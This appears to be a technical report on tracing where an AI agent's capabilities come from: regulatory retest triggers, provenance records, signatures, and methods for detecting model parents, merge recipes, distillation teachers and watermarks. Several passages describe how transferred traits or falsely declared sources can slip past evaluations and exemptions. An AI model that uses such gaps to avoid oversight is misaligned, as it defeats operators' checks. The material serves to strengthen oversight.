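The original act also addressed the teacher model. It required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a frontier model, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The topics listed in the New York State Senate's amended law include no equivalent requirement.

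California's law at least acknowledges the gap. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. The law also directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### Rules that respond to changes in a model

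A developer covered by the California or New York law must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Neither law defines a substantial modification. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, set their own criteria in a published safety framework, so two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether to report it.

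Large developers must also manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and by default they send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. These requirements could subject an internal research model to some scrutiny before release, as OpenAI's own staged measures already do. But if a developer uses an internal model to write training data for a smaller product, neither law specifically requires the developer to test which capabilities the product gained from that data.

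The European Commission's code is the most useful template for a fleet operator, because its triggers for reassessment match the ways agents change in practice. A developer has to update its risk report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. This could be, for example, because the model's capabilities or propensities have changed materially through more post-training, access to new tools, more computing power at run time, or a new way of building the model into a product. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the full assessment before putting the new version on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of time or training.

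The code also has an exemption that could let a transferred trait go undetected. Developers can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher, apart from minor differences, on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. Dang and colleagues' student model might meet this condition, because it learned a tendency to delete things but scored much the same on ordinary benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference in propensity that could materially increase the risk, but it can meet that condition simply because nobody has looked for one.

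Few operators would have to follow the code. Its drafters assumed that the EU's systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. An operator could still adopt the same triggers for its own fleet.

### What would testing the complete agent fix?

If the company retested its agent after every material change, with the same weights, adapters, skill files, tools and harness it will deploy, it would no longer rely on results for an old version or a bare model. It would also catch gains from any of the four routes, as long as they affected an ability on its list. It would detect the new multi-file skill within days.

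The company should test the exact version it plans to deploy. Approving a dataset or a training recipe is not enough, because the same recipe can produce very different agents, as it did with Dang and colleagues' three students.

Retesting would help less with abilities that are outside the list or that the evaluators failed to draw out. An agent that saves memories as it works is a further difficulty, because it can change every day without anyone updating it. The company could regularly test it with a copy of its current memories, but the agent would keep changing between tests.

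The cost depends mainly on how small a change the company wants to detect. If the success rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the number of tasks needed for each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.8 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

A test with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, needs about 290 tasks. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% with the same reliability takes about 1,090. At an assumed $2 per task, testing the new version would cost about $580 or $2,200, and the larger figure is about two-thirds of the $3,200 spent on the training run. Ten adapters would need ten such tests, and each further ability on the list would need its own tasks.

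A longer list also produces more false alarms. If the company tests 20 unrelated abilities that have not changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. The company can reduce these false alarms by repeating any test that shows a change.

A full assessment of dangerous capabilities takes much longer. The European Commission's code suggests at least 20 business days for most systemic risks. A company that changed its agent every month and followed this schedule would spend 240 of the roughly 250 business days in a year on testing. It would be more realistic to run quick automated tests after every change, and a full assessment when those tests show a marked gain or the change is large. This can still miss a dangerous ability that the quick tests don't cover, so the company would also need to run a full assessment from time to time, regardless of the quick tests'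 results.

Even with a positive result, the company would not know where the gain came from. And it would run the test only if it knew from its records that the engineer had changed something.

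## Which records would show where a capability came from?

The company in the running example is most likely to find out about a change to its agent if someone makes a record when the engineer generates the training data or submits it for training. A useful record names every model, dataset, adapter and skill file that went into an agent and describes what each one contributed.

| Route | What to record |
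|---|---|
| Distillation | The teacher's exact version, the prompts, whether the student saw text or probabilities, every filter and grader, and the examples they removed |
| Synthetic data | For each item, the model that wrote, rewrote or graded it, the dataset it came from, and any later edits |
| Merging | Every parent, the shared base, the method, the mixing weights and any random seed |
| Adapters and skill files | The author (a person or a model), the base model, the source data, and a log of which agents loaded the file, when, and alongside what |

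The teacher model, the examples removed from the training data, and the random seed for a merge are easy to leave out of the record. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text, so the saved data doesn't identify the teacher. Removed examples belong in the record because the choice of what to leave out can pass on a trait. DARE randomly drops some of the weight changes from fine-tuning, so nobody can rebuild a DARE merge exactly without its seed.

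Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list what to keep about the training run, including the scripts, software versions, settings, chip type, start and end times, and checksums of the logs and finished files. Training software can collect most of this automatically, but not the teacher model's name if the engineer ran the teacher on another server and brought back only a file of solutions.

### What public records leave out

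A company that uses open models depends on records kept by people outside it. Hugging Face, the largest public model host, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name a model's base model in a metadata field, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and unverified, and puts the share of models that document no parent at over 60%.

The true share may be higher. The 60% figure comes from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), where it refers to models with no documentation at all. The paper also reports that fewer than 30% of models have a named parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) counted over 800,000 models and estimated that at most about 165,000 had a description naming the actual parent. Many other descriptions named only the original model at the root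 of the family. These counts include many models that hardly anyone uses, but Horwitz and colleagues found that popular models often lack information about their lineage and training data too.

Even carefully documented models have gaps in their records. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced 15 model families by hand from their developers' publications. It found 2,778 links between 1,161 models, datasets and other sources, some of which were nine steps away from the finished model. In every family except Alpaca, a small early one, some links led back to an unnamed source. For example, Apple distilled its on-device model from a teacher that its report does not identify.

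Developers can also lose track of their own sources. The makers of Olmo 3 avoided training directly on data from Llama models because of Llama's licence. But Hong and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data includes prompts from OpenThoughts3. Some of those prompts came from another dataset, Big-Math, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them.

A base-model field would not have shown this, because no weights passed from Llama to Olmo. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used AI agents to trace the documented sources of four open releases and verified 1,654 links. In 350 of these links, an upstream source, usually another model, had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data. One model's weights were made from another's in only 28.

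One of the four was DR Tulu, a research agent from the Allen Institute for AI. According to the main text of its paper, OpenAI models generated the training data, but an appendix mentions data from ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. This is good evidence of an unlisted teacher model, though ScholarQA may have been run with a different model.

Reconstructing such links afterwards is hard. Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to trace a single model's sources by hand, and after many hours their list was still not reasonably complete. Their automated method finds only what someone has published, so it too gives a lower bound on the number of sources.

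### Hashes and signatures

Better record-keeping tools already exist, mostly borrowed from software security. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. With the common SHA-256 function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a model file changes its hash just as completely.

A hash can confirm that the deployed file is the one the company tested. It doesn't show how similar two different files are, so a merged model that is 99% the company's own agent has a hash that looks unrelated to the agent's.

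A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A model usually consists of several files, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a single list of all their hashes, called a manifest. Before loading the model, the server checks that the signature is valid and comes from a trusted signer. It then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

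The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry body, publishes a format and free software for this. It released version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 1.1 that October. In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads its AI working group, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that version 1.2 would follow soon. Model repositories have been the first to adopt the format. Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI.

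A signature can cover more than a list of hashes. CoSAI describes three kinds of signed statements, or attestations: that a file has a certain hash, that someone made it from certain inputs by a certain process, or that it has a certain property, such as a test score. An attested test score would help the company in the running example because it applies only to one exact set of files. After the engineer's fine-tuning, the agent would have a new hash with no test score attached, and the server could refuse to load it.

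Each OpenSSF signature file currently holds only one statement, so a model with a long history needs dozens of files. Version 2 is meant to gather all the statements about a model into one file. One proposed layout puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that someone could delete a line. If the deleted line named a parent model, the remaining record would still look valid.

OpenSSF also plans to sign datasets and the instruction files that agents load. Its software treats a model as a folder of files, so the change should be small. An operator could then sign one manifest for a complete agent, covering its weights, adapters, skill files and harness.

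### Records of how a file was made

A signed manifest shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not how it was made. For ordinary software, a specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has the system that builds a program write and sign a record of what went into it. The current version of SLSA, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added rules for protecting source code. Google (2023) proposed keeping the same kind of signed record for machine-learning models.

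If the engineer trained a coding adapter on the company's own cluster, the main parts of the SLSA record could look like this:

| Field | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the finished adapter |
| Build type | LoRA fine-tuning |
| External parameters | Settings the engineer chose, such as the rank and number of passes |
| Resolved dependencies | Hashes of the base model and the dataset |
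| Builder | The company's training cluster |

The teacher is missing from the record because it took no part in this run. The dataset's hash identifies the exact file of solutions, but not the model that wrote them. To identify that model, the company needs a second record, made when the teacher generated the data, that lists the dataset as its subject and the teacher as a dependency. The engineer's private server would not produce this record unless someone set it up to do so.

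If the teacher is a commercial service, there is no weights file to hash. The record can give only the model's name, version and dates of use, and the provider may change the model that runs under that name.

SLSA has three levels for builds. At Level 3, the highest, the record must include every setting through which an outsider could influence the build, but the list of dependencies only has to be a best effort. Each file also gets its own level regardless of what went into it, so an adapter could meet Level 3 even if nobody knows where its training data came from.

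A bill of materials lists what a system is made from. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX became an international standard in 2021, and version 3.0 later added sections for AI models and datasets, so a record can state that a model was trained on a particular dataset. CycloneDX can list a component's ancestors. Sharif writes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A company can sign the finished document to protect it from later changes, but signing does not check whether the entries are accurate. AI bills of materials track direct dependencies, according to Hong and colleagues, who found that many links lay several steps back.

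The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, publishes provenance standards with fields for a dataset's source, how it was created and its permitted uses. A company tracing a capability would still need the name of the model that generated each item, because a single entry for the whole dataset can hide a mix of sources.

The table shows what each kind of record can express about the four routes.

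| Record | Distillation | Synthetic data | Merging | Adapters and skill files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF signature, as of July 2026 | Student's files unchanged, teacher not named | Dataset signing planned | Merged files unchanged, parents not named | Adapter unchanged, skill-file signing planned |
| SLSA build record | Dataset used, and the teacher if data generation has its own record | Generating model, if each step has its own record | Parents and mixing weights | How the file was made, not who loaded it |
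| AI bill of materials | Teacher, if someone enters it | Generating model, if someone enters it | Parents, with mixing weights as a note | The file as a component, not its load history |

SLSA fits merging best, because a merge is a single computation whose inputs are all files. None of the three covers load history, so the server has to log which adapters and skill files it used for each request.

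### A fleet of 40 agents

Suppose the company now has 40 agents, all built on one base model that it has fully evaluated. The company also has two adapters, one for coding and one for writing reports. It has merged the coding adapter into the base model, then merged the result with a public model fine-tuned from the same base.

| What the agents run | What it was made from | Agents |
|---|---|---|
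| Base model alone | Evaluated base model | 14 |
| Base with report adapter | Base, and reports written by staff | 8 |
| Base with coding adapter | Base, and a coding dataset | 12 |
| Merged model | Base, coding adapter and public model | 6 |

The coding dataset contains 8,000 solutions. A model that the company knows about wrote 6,000 of them, and the entry for the other 2,000 is blank. This is the gap in the lineage graph. In words, the two paths that lead from it to the fleet are:

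- **unlisted model** → coding dataset → coding adapter → 12 agents
- **unlisted model** → coding dataset → coding adapter → merged model → 6 agents

The company's rule is that any new or unknown ancestor triggers a retest of every agent downstream of it. If x is the ancestor, the agents to retest are

R(x) = {agents that can be reached from x by following the arrows}

Here that means 12 + 6 = 18 of the 40 agents. The unlisted model has no path to the other 22, so the company can leave them alone.

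If a bill of materials listed only direct ingredients, the company could easily miss six of the 18 agents. The merged model's list would name the base, the coding adapter and the public model, but not the dataset. Someone who searched for everything trained on the dataset would find the adapter and its 12 agents and might stop there. To find the other six, they would also have to search for models built from the adapter, and then for the agents that run on those models.

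An OpenSSF tool for this, GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition), loads signed records into one graph, where a user can mark a dataset as suspect and look up everything built from it. Maruseac called those results the "blast radius". He described this kind of lookup as part of an ideal future supply chain, since it works only if every step has produced a record.

If all the agents in a group have the same files and harness, the company can retest one agent per group instead of all 18. At the earlier estimate of $580 to test one ability, testing two groups would cost $1,160, compared with $10,440 for testing every agent. Agents that have saved different memories are no longer identical, so the company would have to test some of them separately.

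Taken literally, the rule would keep triggering tests forever, because the base model probably has unknown ancestors of its own, as 14 of the 15 families in Hong and colleagues' study did, and all 40 agents descend from it. In a workable version, each gap would trigger one round of tests, and the company would then record the date and results at that gap in the graph. If someone later identified the missing model, it would count as a new ancestor and trigger another round covering that model's known strengths.

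The rule would also have caught the engineer's original change if the server loaded only files with a complete record. The engineer's solutions would have had no record of how they were made. The company would have seen an unknown ancestor and retested the agent, even without learning the stronger model's name.

### False declarations

This works only if unknown sources are left blank. If the person who compiled the coding dataset had credited all 8,000 solutions to the known model, the graph would show no gap and nobody would retest anything. Signing the dataset would not help, because the signature would be just as valid on a false description.

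A signature therefore shows who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. This helps protect against impostors. Maruseac mentions that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models but only one of the accounts belongs to Meta, and a company could use a signature to check whose model it had downloaded. But a signature does not establish that the file's stated origin is true or that the model is safe. CoSAI acknowledges that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness, and SLSA does not cover malicious producers.

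Many false records are honest mistakes. Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude 4 repeated hallucinations that came from Claude 3. Anthropic found that it had inadvertently collected Claude 3's outputs from the web and trained on them. Before that discovery, someone could have sincerely signed a record that was wrong.

Other developers have a reason to mislead. A company that distilled a model in breach of its terms of service would admit the breach by naming that model. Developers also copy models without acknowledgement. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Voluntary records are therefore likely to be least reliable about sources that a developer was not supposed to use.

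### Secrecy and cost

Some developers withhold their sources without lying about them. They may consider their training data a trade secret, and the law often lets them keep it secret. Hong and colleagues point out that California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data but not which model produced it.

A vendor could keep the name of its teacher model secret and still commit to an answer. It would combine the name with a long random number, hash the result, and put the hash in the signed record. In a dispute, it would give the name and the number to an auditor, who could recompute the hash and confirm that the vendor had not changed its answer. Without the random number, anyone could hash the names of all the well-known models and see which one matched.

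This would not help the buyer decide what to test, because they still would not know the teacher's name. A contract could require the vendor to reveal the name in confidence or to share its own test results for the delivered model. If the vendor refuses both, the buyer can record the teacher as unknown and apply the same retest rule.

Keeping records takes little computing. Hashing a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes about a minute, assuming a speed of one gigabyte per second. Staff time is the larger expense, because someone has to connect the training software, the server and the dataset store to the same record-keeping system, and engineers have to stop using files that bypass it. Old datasets take the most work to document, since the people who made them may have left or forgotten which model they used. A company with a limited budget could start by recording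 every new training run and every file its agents load, and mark everything older as unknown.

The effort needed to check whether a declaration is true is harder to predict. CoSAI's approach is for users to stop trusting anyone who signs a false claim. This deters lying only if someone can discover the lie, which requires evidence from the model or its outputs, because the signature on a false record is still valid.

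## Can a model's origin be inferred when the records are missing?

The company in the running example has no record of which model wrote 2,000 of the solutions in its coding dataset, and it has only an uploader's word for where the public model in its merge came from. Tests can often establish the public model's origin, because a model's weights show which base it descends from and sometimes what else went into it. The teacher that wrote the solutions is harder to identify, because weights do not show whose answers a model trained on. An investigator has to study what the student predicts or writes, and needs either a list of candidate teachers or a mark that the teacher's owner planted in advance.

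### Why fine-tuned weights still point to their base

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so the direction of the weight vector stays almost the same. Bin Adil and Aamir credit this observation to HuRef, an earlier method.

Cosine similarity measures the effect. If fine-tuning adds a change at right angles to the original weights and r times as long, the cosine between the old weights and the new ones is

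1 / √(1 + r²)

When fine-tuning makes a change one-fiftieth as long as the original weight vector (r = 0.02), the cosine between the original and fine-tuned weights is 0.9998. Bin Adil and Aamir measured that value between Llama-2-7B and a fine-tuned version of it, Nous-Hermes. Models trained separately start from different random weights, so their corresponding weights agree only by chance. Over millions of weights, the agreements and disagreements nearly cancel, and the cosine is close to 0.

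The tool modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, uses this to find a model's parent. It reads only 100 to 300 MB of a seven-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 15 GB. It chooses which weights to read based on each matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. It compares the cosine and three other features of the weights, such as how widely they spread in each layer, and combines the results into a probability. It reports a match at 0.9 or above and labels anything between 0.5 and 0.9 suggestive.

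The main test used eight candidate bases and 13 public models whose publishers had documented their parents. The tool named the right parent for all 13 and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The lowest probability it assigned to a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it assigned to an unrelated model was 0.66. The test was too small to rule out occasional false matches, since a tool with a false-match rate of 2.8% would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 107 comparisons.

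Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one. The tool also examined SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It returned "no match" because it cannot yet line up models of different depths.

A similarity score can also mislead when readers don't know what unrelated models usually score. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer spread of attention weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Unrelated models commonly score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure, but people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with that range. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore prints the usual scores for unrelated models next to each result.

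### When unrelated models look alike

Instead of comparing weights, some methods run the same text through two models and measure how similar their activations (internal signals) are. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 56 models from seven families, counting any score of at least 0.5 as a sign of common descent. The table shows three of the methods.

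| Method | What it compares | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | Weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | How activations change from layer to layer | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

At this threshold, REEF linked every model to every other. Part of the problem is statistical. With 200 test inputs and 8,192 activations per input, REEF's similarity measure gave two sets of random noise a score of 0.976. A standard correction reduced this to 0.001. But even with the correction, seven unrelated models averaged 0.69, and the same models averaged 0.46 when Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones. Models that train on similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways, so similar activations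 are poor evidence that one model descends from another.

TrFP, the researchers' own method, looks at how much each layer changes the signal that reaches it. If h is the signal before a layer and h′ the signal after it, the main measurement is

‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

TrFP compares the steps models take to reach their signals, because two unrelated models can reach similar signals by different steps. Its perfect score comes from the researchers' own test, so it needs confirmation on other models.

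*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses a narrower set of activations. Its fingerprint is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The method picked the correct base family for all 76 modified models tested. Distillation also affected the fingerprint. Four descendants of Llama-3.1-8B that had been compressed, adapted, fine-tuned or merged had similarities of 0.69 to 0.95 with one another. A fifth, which had been trained on answers from a DeepSeek model, had similarities of only 0.53 to 0.63 with those four. An investigator could tell from this that the fifth model had become less like its relatives, but not which model's answers had caused the change.

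In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared the overall size of the weights in each layer across more than 110 pairs of models. The pattern helped distinguish independently trained models from models in the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which share a training process but no weights. The comparison could suggest who built an undocumented model even if its exact parent is not in any database.

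### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merge adds fractions of several task vectors to a base model, so anyone who has the candidate parents can look for the fractions that best reproduce the result. The earlier example of a three-weight model shows how. The merged model was (1.2, 2.06, 0.42) and the base was (1.0, 2.0, 0.5), so the merge changed the weights by

d = (0.2, 0.06, −0.08)

The coding task vector was c = (0.4, 0, −0.2) and the report task vector was r = (0, 0.3, 0.1). The investigator wants the numbers a and b that bring a·c + b·r as close as possible to d. Least squares finds them by minimising the sum of the squared differences, which leads to two equations:

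(c·c)a + (c·r)b = c·d, or 0.20a − 0.02b = 0.096

(c·r)a + (r·r)b = r·d, or −0.02a + 0.10b = 0.010

The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the proportions the engineer used, and it fits all three weights exactly. In a real model the fit would be inexact, because of rounding and the noise that methods such as DARE add, but millions of weights would still be enough to determine a few proportions.

Subtracting the base first is essential because models that share a base have nearly identical weights, and many different mixtures would otherwise fit almost equally well. The task vectors that remain usually point in quite different directions, which makes the proportions much easier to tell apart.

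Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on merges whose makers had published the recipe. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, the tool used the small samples of weights it had already collected to estimate proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, whose proportions vary from layer to layer, the estimates for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

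Adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little, even if that parent played no part in making the model. The tool therefore reports a merge only if allowing a mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. The threshold is 30% because an ordinary fine-tuned model that is not a merge can show a reduction of about 25%. NeuralPipe's reduction was 78%. Monarch's was only 22%, so the tool labelled the result ambiguous, although the proportions it printed were nearly correct.

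The result also depends on which candidate parents the investigator includes. If the investigator in the three-weight example knew about the coding model but not the report model, the best fit would be a = 0.48, and the leftover change would be 28% as long as d. This would show that something was missing, but not whether it was another parent or extra training. With real models, an incomplete list can also produce false leads. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of one model, the tool assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent.

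The company could use this method to check the merged model behind its six agents, since it has the base, the coding adapter and the public model. An adapter folded into the base is also easy to detect if the base is available. Subtracting the base weights leaves the product BA. Because A has only 16 rows, BA has rank at most 16, which makes its structure recognisably simpler than that of the changes from ordinary fine-tuning.

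### Why distillation leaves no such trace

If the company ran modelDNA on the agent that the engineer trained on the stronger model's solutions, the tool would probably report a confident match with the approved base model. That match would be correct, but it would provide no information about the stronger model.

Distillation adjusts the student's weights without copying any from the teacher. If the teacher comes from another family, it has different units in a different order, so the two models' weights can't be compared one by one. If the teacher shares the student's base, their weights will look alike whether or not one taught the other. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore describe distillation as invisible to every method that looks only at weights.

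However, training on a teacher's answers changes what the student predicts. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used this change to pick out the teachers of image classifiers and image generators from a list of candidates. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) did the same for language models.

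An obvious approach is to collect answers from each candidate teacher and see whose answers the student finds most predictable. This usually fails, because some models write text that every other model finds predictable. Rawat and colleagues instead measure how much more predictable a teacher's answers have become since an earlier version of the student, called the reference. For a candidate teacher T, the score is

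score(T) = average over prompts of [ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)]

Here x is a prompt and y is T's answer to it. ℓ_S is the student's average loss (−ln p) per token on that answer, and ℓ_R is the reference's. A high score means the student predicts T's answers much better than it used to.

In a made-up example, an investigator tests three candidates:

| Candidate | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
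|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Model C | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The student predicts Model B's answers best, but so did its earlier version. Model A is the most likely teacher because the student predicts Model A's answers far better than the earlier version did.

### How well does the comparison work?

Rawat and colleagues trained students from four small models, using three teachers and two sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. Most students trained on about 1,000 answers. They kept the 19 students that had improved and tested each with questions from the set it had not trained on. The score identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Plain predictability identified the right one for only 2, fewer than the about five expected from guessing. In a separate test with one small model, 32 training examples were enough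 to identify each of the three teachers.

The method also ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among ten candidates for each of seven public models that had learned from it. This required R1's full reasoning. With only R1's final answers, the method ranked R1 first for none of the seven, probably because the students had mostly learned from the much longer reasoning text. Investigators may have the same difficulty when the model they suspect is closed and hides its reasoning.

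All these tests included the true teacher on the list, but an investigator often has to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher at all. For this, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a margin set using students whose teachers are known. This rule was right in 63 of 76 cases for new students of familiar teachers, meaning those used to set the margin, but in only 46 of 76 for students of an unfamiliar teacher. They also removed the true teacher from the list for each of the 19 students. The full test, which requires both sets of questions to point to the same model, then identified a wrong model as the teacher 5 times when the true teacher was unfamiliar and never when it was familiar. An unmonitored model is quite likely to be an unfamiliar teacher, so the less accurate results are the better guide for a fleet operator.

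The method needs an earlier version of the student. An operator that keeps its old weights has an advantage over an outsider here, because it has the exact version from before the training. The choice of version matters because the method always worked with an instruction-tuned Llama model as the reference, but failed with a base model, when tested on a Llama student of GPT-OSS-120B.

The company's coding dataset would still be a problem. The method assumes one teacher in the last stage of training, but the dataset mixes a known model's solutions with the unlabelled ones. The company could train a spare copy of its agent on only the 2,000 unlabelled solutions, then compare it with the untouched agent. This should work best if one model wrote all the unlabelled solutions and the company can guess which models to test. If one model wrote the solutions and another rewrote them, Rawat and colleagues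 do not know which of the two their method would identify.

Once the teacher is known, a similar comparison can show where its influence appears. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely the teacher and the student before distillation were to write each sentence in the distilled student's output. It attributes a sentence to the teacher if the teacher's probability is much higher. Such sentences appeared in answers to new questions, especially near the beginning, where the student analyses the problem and plans its work.

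### What the comparison suggests about QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to three cases in which nobody outside the developers knows the answer. They describe the results as preliminary.

The clearest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its preview version came out in November 2024 and its final version in March 2025. DeepSeek-R1 came out between them, in January 2025. With the preview as the reference, R1 scored highest on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. The release dates also fit, so Alibaba may have trained the final version on R1's answers.

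For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The researchers then looked for a second sign in unusual characters, which o1 and o3 use more often than most models do. They measured how much a student's advantage over its reference shrinks when they replace those characters with plain codes. The reduction was 0.06 to 0.07 for students trained on o1's answers and 0.94 for R1. R1's figure is so far above the known cases that it may have another cause, such as the use of a much older DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and one of the paper's authors works at OpenAI.

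The evidence about OpenAI's own GPT-OSS models is the weakest. No suitable earlier version exists, so GPT-2 XL, a far older model, was used instead. DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers, but if they learned from o1 and OpenAI also used o1 to train GPT-OSS, that could explain the resemblance. A high score may therefore identify another model that learned from the same teacher, rather than the teacher.

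### Marks that a teacher leaves in its students

The owner of a teacher model can make it easier to recognise by marking its outputs. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the division changes depending on the previous two tokens. The software makes the teacher produce green tokens slightly more often. A reader without the key notices little, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the same bias.

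To test a suspected student, the owner measures how often it chooses green tokens. An unmarked model should do so half the time. If a student does so with frequency g over n separate contexts, the probability of a result at least this high by chance is at most

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

For g = 0.52, 1,000 contexts give p = 0.45, which means nothing. With 10,000 contexts, the same small preference gives p = 0.0003.

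Marking has a cost, because it sometimes pushes the teacher away from the best token. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduce this cost by concentrating on the tokens that will teach the student most. They use a small stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives a token the probability q, and all green tokens together the probability L, they adjust the teacher's preference for the token in proportion to

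q(1 − L) if the token is green, and −qL if it is red

Suppose the stand-in gives "read" a probability of 0.6, "test" 0.3 and "edit" 0.1, and that "read" and "edit" are green. Then L = 0.7, and the adjustments are 0.18 for "read", −0.21 for "test" and 0.03 for "edit". The ordinary scheme would raise "read" and "edit" by the same amount, even though a student is unlikely to learn much from a token it rarely writes.

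On grade-school mathematics, this method gave a typical p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary scheme at the same loss of teacher accuracy. It also worked when the student came from a different family than the stand-in. The signal weakened as the share of marked text in the student's training data fell. That share could be small in practice, since a provider may mark only its answers to requests it finds suspicious, and datasets often mix text from several models.

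te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the mark in the teacher's weights instead. Their method works on models that send each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. They train three secretly chosen experts to prefer green tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, sees where those experts would have been active, and counts the green tokens that follow.

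They then trained an ordinary Llama model, which has no experts, on 40,000 texts from a marked teacher. The test detected the mark in 79.2% of the student's texts when it was trained on one teacher's texts and 81.1% when it was trained on another's. It gave false alarms on 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from control students, which were trained on texts from the same teachers without the mark.

Neither method helps much with an unmonitored teacher, because it will usually carry no mark. If it does, only someone with the owner's key can look for the mark, and te Lintelo and colleagues' test also requires the marked model. Marks could be more useful inside a company, where a developer that marked its internal research model could later test whether a product had learned from it.

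### How many of the alarms are false?

Even with a detection rate of 79.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, the reliability of an alarm depends on how common marked students are. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 texts from different sources, and 2% of them come from a marked student. The test would flag about 16 of those 20 texts and about 14 of the other 980, so nearly half of the alarms would be false.

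| | Texts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| From a marked student | 20 | 20 × 0.792 ≈ 16 |
| From other sources | 980 | 980 × 0.014 ≈ 14 |

About 16 of the 30 alarms are correct, so an investigator who accused a developer based on one flagged text would be wrong nearly half the time.

Pooling results from several texts by the same source greatly reduces errors. Suppose the investigator collects five texts from each of 1,000 sources and flags a source only if at least three of its texts test positive. If the results are independent, this rule catches a marked student 94% of the time and wrongly flags about one in 37,000 other sources. If 20 of the 1,000 sources are marked students, the investigator would expect about 19 correct flags and 0.03 false ones.

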